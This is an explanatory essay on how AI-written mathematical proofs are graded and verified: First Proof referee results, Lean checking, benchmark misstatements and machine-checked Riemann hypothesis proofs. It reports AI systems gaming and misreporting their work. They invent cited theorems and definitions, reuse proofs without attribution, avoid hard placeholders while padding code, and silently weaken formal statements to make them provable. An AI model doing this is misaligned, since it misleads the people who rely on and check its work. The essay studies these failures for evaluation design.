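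InternetUA also reports an unofficial result from Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures. He gave the 2026 problems to four AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot, and announced that all four had scored 42. This is plausible, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also completed all six problems in the AutoFyn test, and any careful and competent grader should give a complete proof the same score as the coordinators would. Official marking matters more for an entry like NVIDIA's, which won gold only because it got one point on each of two problems it hadn't solved. Outside graders without the official scheme could easily have given each attempt 0 or 2.

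## What happened when referees graded AI research proofs blind?

In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test AI systems on problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In June 2026 the organisers had experts referee AI proofs much as a journal would, without telling them which system had written each proof. Nature described it as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems missing from the models' training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

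An earlier batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Eleven mathematicians published ten questions and gave everyone a week to try them. OpenAI, researchers and amateurs took part, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Participants then discussed the answers on an online forum, and the only verdict was whatever they agreed on. To help other experts judge the answers, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published their own proofs in *First Proof Solutions and Comments* and discussed the best answers they had got from public AI systems beforehand.

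Nobody could verify how much help the systems had received either. OpenAI said it had run its model with limited human supervision and had sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that looked fruitful. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, on the blog siliconreckoner, calls this strictly against the project's rules, but the organisers later wrote that they hadn't enforced any rules.

### How the second batch worked

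For the second batch, the organisers ran and graded everything themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They chose ten problems from a wide range of fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that one outside expert had checked. The setters also tried their problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten. The results therefore apply to problems that some AI models had already failed to solve.

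Four systems took part, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which got a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and check its work. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other two came from UCLA and Princeton. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6.

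The editors gave the solutions random animal names and sent each solution to two or three of 30 referees, who met at Harvard for two days. The referees knew that AI systems had written all the solutions, and they graded no human proofs alongside them. The test therefore can't show whether they would have given a colleague's proof more benefit of the doubt, as most of the mathematicians Weber interviewed said they would.

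After reading the reports, the editors gave each solution one of four verdicts. The first two counted as a pass.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or correct mathematics with bad writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that needs significant work | 3 |
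| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knows the field correcting the error. The solution needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust that person's correction without reviewing it, and major revisions otherwise.

The First Proof rule specifies who must be able to fill a gap, which graders often leave unclear, and that person is not the author. For example, the short proof that n! is never a square uses Bertrand's postulate without stating it. Any number theorist could name the missing theorem, so the proof would need only minor revisions under this rule. An olympiad grader could reasonably object that the contestant had skipped the whole difficulty. The rule suits a mathematician who wants to know whether a proof is nearly usable, but a model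 can get credit for a step that only the referee knows how to supply.

### What passed

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil had six passes, the UCLA system and ChatGPT had five each, and Princeton's system, Momus, had one. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven", presumably because ProofCouncil would probably have passed Problem 6 as well. The Momus team reported that timeouts had corrupted its run, so its nine rejections aren't a fair measure of the system. Without Momus, 16 of 29 solutions passed.

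As in an olympiad, few solutions received middle grades. Only three received a verdict of "major revisions", two on Problem 10 and one on Problem 8. No system passed either problem, and the editors rejected every solution to Problem 4.

ChatGPT cost $117 for all ten problems, compared with $3,186 for ProofCouncil and $4,799 for the UCLA system. Both harnesses relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so their teams paid much more for the same model and gained at most one more pass than ChatGPT alone.

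A pass didn't always require a complete answer. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a weighted average of biased coin flips reaches its expected value, p, with probability at least p. The setters suspect that this holds for every p up to 1/3, but their new proof covers only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family of values that appears to be new. It also found counterexamples for every other p between 1/3 and 1. All three referees recommended minor revisions. Momus proved only the first family, which was already known, and wrongly guessed that no other value above zero works, and the editors rejected its solution. The referees had to decide how much progress was enough on an open-ended problem like this. A marking scheme that required the setters' own result would have failed ProofCouncil.

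Solutions could also be correct without resembling the setters' proof. Problem 9 was to describe what certain coefficients in algebra count. Three systems gave different correct descriptions, and none matched the setters'. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil proved a stronger intermediate result than the setters had, and all three referees called the solution essentially flawless.

### Where the failed proofs went wrong

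The worst failure was ChatGPT's solution to Problem 4, which Abouzaid and colleagues label 4C (Problem 4, System C). The problem requires an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes that don't increase area. ChatGPT stated a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an older paper by Larry Guth, who had also set the problem. It then deduced the answer from this theorem, which does not appear in Guth's paper.

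OpenAI's prompt told the model to give proofs or careful citations for every step and not to stop until it had a complete proof. This may have encouraged it to invent a source, though other systems invented things too. Momus made up a definition on Problem 10 and cited a paper older than the general concept it was defining.

ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4 was much better. It made progress beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. The editors still rejected it, which was correct under the rules because the remaining inequality didn't look promising. As a result, an honest partial answer got the same verdict as an invented theorem.

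The error in 5C, ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5, was much harder to find. The problem is to determine whether an equation with constant random disturbances can have more than one invariant measure, a distribution of states that stays the same over time. ChatGPT correctly found one. To prove there was no other, it needed a certain property to hold from every starting state, and it cited a theorem for this. But the theorem guarantees the property only from almost every starting state, which allows exceptions that have probability zero under the distribution already found. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a second distribution made up entirely of those exceptions.

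ChatGPT had correctly called this property the "key point" of the argument. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. A grader had to notice the difference between "every" and "almost every" and know that it mattered here, not just check that the cited theorem exists.

Both solutions fit a pattern that referees noticed across the batch. The systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and hurry over the hardest ones. They often said that a key claim followed from standard arguments, or cited papers that didn't contain it. In 8C, ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly and at length, but gave only one vague paragraph for the crucial step, citing important works unrelated to the claim. In 3C, it based the proof on two lemmas that its sources didn't contain. Even a slightly weaker form of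 one of them would settle a version of a conjecture that is still open.

Correct solutions showed the same pattern to a lesser degree. The UCLA system's answer to Problem 9, which passed, includes the explanation "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". All four systems solved Problem 7, but they explained standard facts at more length than a topologist needs and left out some of the less standard arguments.

A referee who samples lines at random from such a proof will mostly find correct ones, so it is much more useful to know in advance which step is hard. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set Problem 8, had predicted that an AI system would have the most trouble with the last of three steps, verifying that the map it constructs has the required properties. They put the chance of a clear and correct verification at 40% to 50%, and none of the four systems passed.

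The referees found ProofCouncil's answer to that problem, 8A, the hardest to classify. Its proof relies on a claim it presented as known. It cited two papers, but one proves only a special case of the claim and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They had some ideas but agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

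Under the editors' rule, 8A clearly needed more than minor revisions. Choosing between major revisions and rejection was harder, because it depended on whether the strategy could be saved, and nobody could know that without doing the research. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two referees recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection. The editors rejected 8A. Neither verdict is a pass, so the choice didn't affect the score, but it would matter to anyone using the verdicts to measure how close a system came to passing.

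### Correct answers to the wrong question

On Problem 4, the UCLA system proved a weaker theorem than the problem asked for, one that followed from standard facts. The referees rejected it easily because Guth had stated exactly what he wanted. When a problem is less precise, a system can find an easy reading of it and produce a correct but useless proof.

Google DeepMind met this difficulty in early 2026, when it tried its AI on problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Its expert graders therefore separated technically correct answers from answers that addressed the intended question. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the AI screened 700 conjectures that Thomas Bloom's online catalogue listed as open, and human experts judged that 13 had been addressed. For eight of those, the system had found a solution that was already published. The other five solutions seemed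 to be both new and the system's own work.

Problem 289 in the same catalogue shows how much the interpretation of a problem can matter. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether, for every large enough k, 1 can be written as a sum over k intervals of whole numbers, where an interval such as 3, 4, 5 contributes 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5. If the intervals may overlap, a short argument shows that it can. The catalogue requires a gap between the intervals and at least two numbers in each, which makes the problem much harder. An AI system that proved the overlapping version would have made no mathematical error, and a grader who checked only its steps would give it full marks.

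An expert can catch an invalid step by reading the proof, but to catch a misread question, they also have to know why someone asked it. Before the test, First Proof had the setters write a statement of what was new in their solution and how difficult they thought the problem was. Graders of Erdős's problems can't get such a statement from him because he is dead.

### Correct, but unfit to publish

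Solution 7B, the UCLA system's answer to Problem 7, was correct, but the referees agreed that it didn't meet publication standards. They found it far too long, and it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. They had to guess that the word referred to a condition in the problem, and the proof worked under that reading.

The editors had told referees that a comprehensible and correct solution should never get a verdict worse than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The editors gave 7B minor revisions, so it passed, although Jiang and colleagues report that one of its three referees had recommended major revisions. That referee may have departed from the rule, or may have doubted that a proof with an undefined central term was comprehensible.

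The same rule protected solutions with serious citation failures. Richard Schwartz based Problem 2 on a theorem he had published in 2025 about paper Möbius bands. He worded it so that an AI would have to either come up with its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt the proof there. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and reused its terminology and the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues think a journal would probably have immediately rejected a human submission that did this. The UCLA system cited two much older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited him, but only as background to another part of the proof.

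All three solutions passed with minor revisions. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed. Ignoring these citation problems is sensible when testing whether AI can produce correct proofs. But a journal editor then can't use the pass rate to judge how many of the papers would be acceptable. The pass rate can also overstate originality, since a system that doesn't name its source may appear to have had the idea itself.

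### How closely did the referees agree?

The referees rarely disagreed about whether a solution should pass. In the recommendations that Jiang and colleagues list, they split only on 7B. Several of these researchers belong to the UCLA team that entered the test, but the decisions in their table match the ones the editors published. For 1B and 1C, the table has one referee choosing "essentially flawless" where the editors' summaries have "minor revisions", but both ratings are passes.

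There were 83 pairs of referees who had read the same solution, and 81 of those pairs agreed on whether it should pass, or 97.6%. Of the 100 recommendations in the table, 44 were passes, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.44² + 0.56² ≈ 0.51. This gives

κ = (0.976 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) ≈ 0.95

The corresponding figure for the NeurIPS committees in 2021 was 0.34. Of the pairs of referees grading the same solution, 82% gave exactly the same verdict, and none differed by more than one category.

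These referees probably agreed so often partly because they mainly judged correctness, whereas the NeurIPS committees also had to decide which papers were interesting enough. Many of the solutions were also easy to classify. Several of the rejected ones included a statement that they were incomplete, and others were attempts to prove something false. The referees would probably have disagreed more if all the proofs had looked right and half had contained a single hidden error.

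The referees also worked in the same building for two days and could ask one another mathematical questions. The questions were only for clarification, and the editors told the referees to make their own judgements, but a question such as "Does this paper really contain that theorem?" can alert a colleague to an error they had missed. Such exchanges probably made the verdicts more accurate, but because of them we can't infer from the kappa how often a referee working alone would have caught the error. For 8A, the referees debated the verdict itself.

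The referees had other information in common. The same small group read several answers to each problem, and one referee of Problem 1 repeated a complaint from their review of a similar solution. Referees' comments on Problem 4 show that they knew the setter's proof. A referee of Problem 2 noted that a solution cited other papers and found it "pretty shocking that mine is not", so the referee was evidently Schwartz, who had set the problem. He could recognise his own argument better than anyone, but he wasn't an independent judge of how closely a solution resembled his work.

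The editors didn't plant any errors, so the test doesn't measure how many the referees missed. If all three referees overlooked a false step in a solution, the solution counts as a pass until someone else finds the mistake. The organisers published all the solutions and reports, so others can look for such mistakes.

They also published the editors' reasons, which matter because the editors didn't simply follow the majority. The editors rejected 8A although two of its three referees had chosen major revisions. On Problem 7, ChatGPT and Momus each got one recommendation of essentially flawless and two of minor revisions. The editors rated ChatGPT's solution essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to Momus's, which used notation that most mathematicians would consider incorrect.

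### The third batch

First Proof (2026) published the results of its third batch on October 14, after 30 reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University. The ten problems were new, with human solutions of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so they no longer had to give a single overall verdict on a correct proof with terrible citations.

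Scores could also be negative, to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues report that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, that a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct, and that a system got 0 for declining to answer. If a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, a system would gain on average from submitting only when it was more than 50% likely to be right. In the second batch, a wrong answer scored no worse than no answer.

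| System | Main AI models | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 |
| OpenAI, tested directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, which anyone can download | 0 |

Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. On correctness alone it looks worse than MerLean, but a mathematician who had to check every submission might prefer a system that sometimes declines to answer. Every solution from Humanize contained major errors, and its run cost about $2,000, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra.

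First Proof calculates that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. ProofCouncil's gain seems to include the problem it got no credit for in June because of technical errors, since the editors had passed only six of its solutions. The problems and the scoring had changed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But each of the ten new problems was solved by at least one system, whereas three problems went unsolved in June.

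The separate scores for other qualities improved less. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got a negative average score for exposition, even though nine of the ten were correct. The next batch, due in January 2027, will test downloadable models separately to find out how they fail.

Jiang and colleagues also ran their own system, Ansatz, on both batches without web access. It solved nine problems completely in each, and they counted a partial answer to Problem 3 of the second batch as a tenth pass. These totals aren't comparable with First Proof's, because an AI verifier accepted the proofs and no referees graded them. For the third batch, a second language model compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers but didn't review the proofs. A comparison like that would have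 passed 4C, since ChatGPT's invented theorem led to the conclusion Guth had asked for.

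## What does a proof assistant settle, and what does it leave to people?

The First Proof referees had to look for steps that didn't follow, and nobody knows how many they missed. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step by machine, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it. But somebody first has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the machine checks only that formal version. AI systems can now write these formal versions in days, so more AI-generated arguments come with the claim that Lean has checked them.

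### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem two_eq_two :
    2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The first line names the theorem, the second is the formal statement that 2 equals 2, and the third is the proof. The instruction `rfl`, short for reflexivity, proves an equation by showing that both sides are the same.

Lean turns this instruction into a proof term, a full record of which rule applies at each step. A small program called the kernel then checks that the term proves exactly the formal statement. If the second line were 2 = 3, `rfl` would fail and Lean would report an error. The software that builds proof terms may have bugs, and the AI model may have guessed the instructions. Neither matters as long as the kernel is right, because it checks the finished term.

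Every proof has to start from something, so Lean has axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Three standard ones cover ordinary mathematics. Users can declare others, so someone could make the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. To guard against this, Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

A user can also write `sorry` in place of a proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) describes `sorry` as a universal proof. Lean accepts it for any statement, even 2 = 3, but gives a warning. Mathematicians use it to plan long proofs. They state the lemmas they need, put `sorry` under each, check that the main theorem follows from them, and then fill in the missing proofs.

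*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) gives the usual condition for success: the code must compile, contain no `sorry` and depend only on the standard axioms. A proof that meets this condition passes, and any other proof fails, even if its only gap is one that every olympiad grader would overlook. Lean's automatic tools can, however, fill many routine gaps.

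### Can an unfinished formal proof earn partial credit?

At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, after people had translated the problems into Lean for it. AlphaProof and a second system together missed gold by one point. Students can earn single points for unfinished work, but a search that hasn't found a complete Lean proof may produce little that a coordinator can give points for. The Nature paper about AlphaProof's result came out in November 2025, according to Lean's project timeline. By then, models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English had reached the gold-medal standard.

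The obvious substitute for partial credit is to count how many lemmas a model has proved, or how many placeholders are left. Take the claim that n! is never a perfect square when n is greater than 1. A formal proof could use four lemmas:

1. There is a prime p greater than n/2 and no larger than n.
2. This prime divides n!.
3. The square of this prime doesn't divide n!.
4. If a prime divides a perfect square, then so does the square of that prime.

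Suppose a model proves the last three lemmas and leaves `sorry` under the first. It has proved three of the four, or 75%, but the one it skipped, essentially Bertrand's postulate, is the only hard one. If the model now splits each finished lemma into five trivial ones, it will have proved 15 of 16, or 94%, without getting any closer to a full proof.

In this example, the model could fill the gap by citing Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, which includes Bertrand's postulate. On an open problem, there may be nothing to cite. The missing lemma may even be false. If the model had used 3 instead of a large prime, it would have needed a lemma that 3 occurs exactly once in the prime factorization of n!, and nobody could replace that `sorry` with a proof.

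AI systems do produce this kind of false progress. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes "unproductive wrapping", in which an AI agent adds more and more code around a problem while one `sorry` still stands in for the whole proof. To prevent this, its Trellis system makes the agent keep breaking the written proof into finer steps. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that a language model sometimes worked on the easier cases and avoided the harder placeholders. If models do this often, the last few placeholders will be much harder than the average one.

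The number of placeholders can also go up for good reasons. In a project described in *LeanMarathon* (2026), finished proofs went back to being placeholders 12 times because the system had changed a statement they depended on. If the new statements were better, the project had progressed even though the higher count made it look worse.

A complete proof of a weaker theorem is easier to credit than a partial proof of the full one. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard points out that the accompanying code proves only one of the paper's corollaries, though he considers that impressive too. An expert can judge the value of that corollary much more easily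 than the value of a proof with 94% of its lemmas finished. Graders could therefore choose intermediate theorems and assign their point values before the model starts.

### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Buzzard gives an example of a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The author should have required a, b and c to be positive.

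Someone would probably notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. In a benchmark, it would make models look weaker than they are. A misstatement that makes the theorem easier does more harm, because the proof assistant accepts the proof and nothing seems wrong.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found one of these in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The formal statement was meant to say that N is the smallest period of a repeating sequence, so it required that no number below N be a period. But 0 always counts as a period, since shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No N could meet the problem's conditions, and in logic any claim about something that can't exist is true. A model could therefore prove the formal statement without doing any combinatorics.

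Some of Lean's conventions can also mislead people. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. This makes "if a − b = 0, then a = b" false for Lean's natural numbers, though a reader would take it to be obviously true. Lean also gives the value 0 to division by zero and to infinite sums that don't converge. *LeanMarathon* reports that the convention for sums hid that several statements lacked a necessary condition.

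Such mistakes are common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used set of competition problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five benchmarks and their many variants, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. The variants repeat many of the same problems and some of the other warnings are false alarms, so the warning counts aren't error rates. But correcting the statements raised some of the AI provers' scores and lowered others.

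Careful experts make these mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed every translation in depth. AI models they then used to audit the results found mistakes in 11 of the 50. The team fixed these before publishing the dataset, and nobody has found another since.

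These 50 theorems were also mostly the easier ones to translate. The team had rated 207 papers by how hard their main theorems would be to write in Lean, and translated none of the 74 in the two hardest groups. Translators would probably make more mistakes on those theorems.

In seven other cases, the audit found that the published theorem itself was missing an assumption. One of these theorems gives a bound that involves the logarithm of a quantity. The bound fails when the quantity is 1, because its logarithm is then 0, so the theorem needs to say that the quantity is at least 2. Mathematicians supply such conditions without noticing, and a referee who did notice would hardly reject the paper, but a formal statement has to include them.

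A formal statement may be only a few lines long and still be very hard to check, because it can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom Math has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions are crucial to the statement's meaning, including those of the "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. He hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence here, since a list of groups with a mistake in it would probably be impossible to prove complete. But the proof wouldn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

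Buzzard counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but someone who read only "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

### A checked theorem can accompany a faulty argument

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Suppose a model has written the bad proof about n!, with its false claim that 3 occurs exactly once. That step fails when the model tries to translate it into Lean, so the model switches to a large prime, finds a valid proof and reports that Lean has verified the theorem. The theorem is now certain, but the written proof is still wrong.

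Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this kind of mismatch occurs in practice. Their main example is OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result, where they find that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can, in general, resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. This theorem covers every possible text, including hopelessly unclear ones, so it doesn't show that a particular translation is wrong.

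A mismatch between the written argument and the Lean proof is harmless if the aim is to find out whether the theorem is true. But if a grader is scoring the written reasoning, the Lean proof, like a correct final answer, shows only that the model reached a true conclusion. Somebody still has to check that the written argument proves it. Alternatively, the grader can treat the Lean proof as the model's submission and the written version as an explanation of it.

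### What an audit checks

An audit of a Lean proof covers four main things:

1. The statement. A mathematician who knows Lean reads the formal theorem and compares it with the informal one.
2. The definitions that the statement uses, and the definitions that those use in turn.
3. The axioms. The list should contain only the standard ones, and no `sorry`.
4. The proof term. At least one independently written kernel should accept it as well as Lean's own.

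The definitions usually take the most human effort. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how a team had language models formalise a theorem from quantum computing theory. The team and an author of one of the source papers then traced every definition behind the main theorem down to Lean's basic notions, looking for extra assumptions and weakened conclusions.

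Checking a proof's axioms takes one command, but skipping the check can let invalid proofs through. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 44 proofs from one model compiled, but an audit rejected 19 of them for relying on a placeholder. In another project it cites, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition.

The auditor also has to check that the statement hasn't changed. In the compiler project, the language model silently weakened statements to make them easier to prove, and the researchers noticed only when they came to prove the top-level theorem. A program called Comparator guards against this. According to the documentation on Lean's package site, the auditor puts the intended theorem in a separate file and lists the permitted axioms, and the program checks the submitted proof against both.

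The reason for a second kernel became clear in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple procedure on whole numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry` and Lean accepted it, but it was wrong. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. The proof used this flaw to derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix within an hour of receiving a small example.

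An independent kernel called nanoda had also accepted the false proof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a sign that second checkers are a burden with little benefit. He knew of no case where a second checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel.

De Moura's account is more encouraging. Nanoda missed the error because of an unrelated bug that its developer had already fixed, but the version that accepted the proof was a week out of date. An AI system from OpenAI then searched Lean's kernel for more mistakes, and nanoda caught every one the system found. So a second kernel can catch errors, although these came from a deliberate search rather than a proof anyone was relying on. The two kernels may also be less independent than they look. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had read about the nanoda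 bug.

### From Kepler to Riemann

Referees could not fully certify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof combined a long written argument with very large computer calculations. Hales and his collaborators therefore formalised it, using proof assistants older than Lean. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that this took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. The formal proof settled the question that the referees couldn't, but few mathematicians could put that much work into checking a theorem.

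By 2026, producing a formal proof took far less work. In September, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI system had written in 11 days. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Alpöge wrote in his announcement that producing a written version with enough detail would be routine, but that the result would be huge and unreadable.

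The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was easy to audit because Mathlib already had one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports on the project that added it, so experts had settled what the theorem should say long before there was a proof it could be tailored to. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the treemap site pengowray, shows that the whole claim fits in two of the 175,187 files. The other files only support it, and no human has to read them to know that the theorem is true.

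The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) cites as grounds that dozens of people had compiled the code and two separate tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. They checked an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

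Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that just reading the 17 million lines would take one person more than 13 working years. Nanoda checked the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to the log that Sutherland (2026) published in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

A conventional 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared on the same day as Alpöge's proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. A search like that can quickly show that a proof fails. But if the readers had found nothing, mathematicians still wouldn't have known whether they had missed an error.

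Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of Alpöge's proof with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same five theorems, with identical statements, and that six kernels accept it. The new version is less than 1/200 as long as the original, so the original's length was a poor measure of how much mathematics the theorem needed. Anyone who tracked progress on the first version by counting lines or lemmas would mostly have counted material the proof didn't need.

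### Objections to machine-checked proof

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read its proof, criticise it and use its ideas elsewhere. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers and raises three objections, called specification, regress and utility.

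Specification is the problem of getting the formal statement right. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. It is true of a cube but not of a picture frame, for which V − E + F is 0. Euler had no precise way to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians needed about a century to find one. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to choose subtly wrong definitions and then prove irrelevant theorems flawlessly.

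The evidence from benchmarks supports DeMillo and Lipton. But Euler's mistake and the missing assumptions in seven Annals papers arose without a computer. Writing a theorem formally forces the author to choose a definition, which a reader can then inspect and dispute. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that no truly interesting theorem will ever get a clean bill of health, since the Riemann hypothesis got one within a day.

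It was an unusually favourable case, though. Buzzard notes that just stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that formal checking always ends with a person judging that some formal object means what mathematicians intended. AI can now produce certified theorems much faster than people can make these judgements. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

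The regress objection is that the checker is also software, so somebody has to check that too. DeMillo and Lipton say a mathematician has to trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. But the model's reasoning doesn't have to be trusted, because the kernel checks the proof whatever produced it. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of some papers as evidence that the verification process is fragile, but Buzzard reports that the three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. DeMillo and Lipton blame the Collatz failure on blind spots that the two kernels shared, whereas de Moura found two unrelated bugs.

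Some trust always remains, and one false theorem in a shared library could be used to prove anything. Lean's developers have reduced that risk. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it, so the guarantee doesn't come from outside the system. Because the compiler could also contain a bug, the developers made a second version, con-ron, in a different programming language. A false theorem would now get through only if several separate programs failed on the same proof, which is much stronger protection than a single referee who reads the main steps.

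DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is that an unreadable proof is useless even if it is correct, because people learn from it only whether it has been verified. But that can be very useful to know. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof of the hypothesis, even an unreadable one, would make them unconditional. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody goes through the literature removing such conditions. That may be so, but a mathematician who wants to use one of those theorems would no longer have to worry about whether its condition holds.

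The objection is stronger for people who hoped to learn something from the proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, and that a proof needs both qualities to justify mathematicians' beliefs. Cutts quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year earlier that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof.

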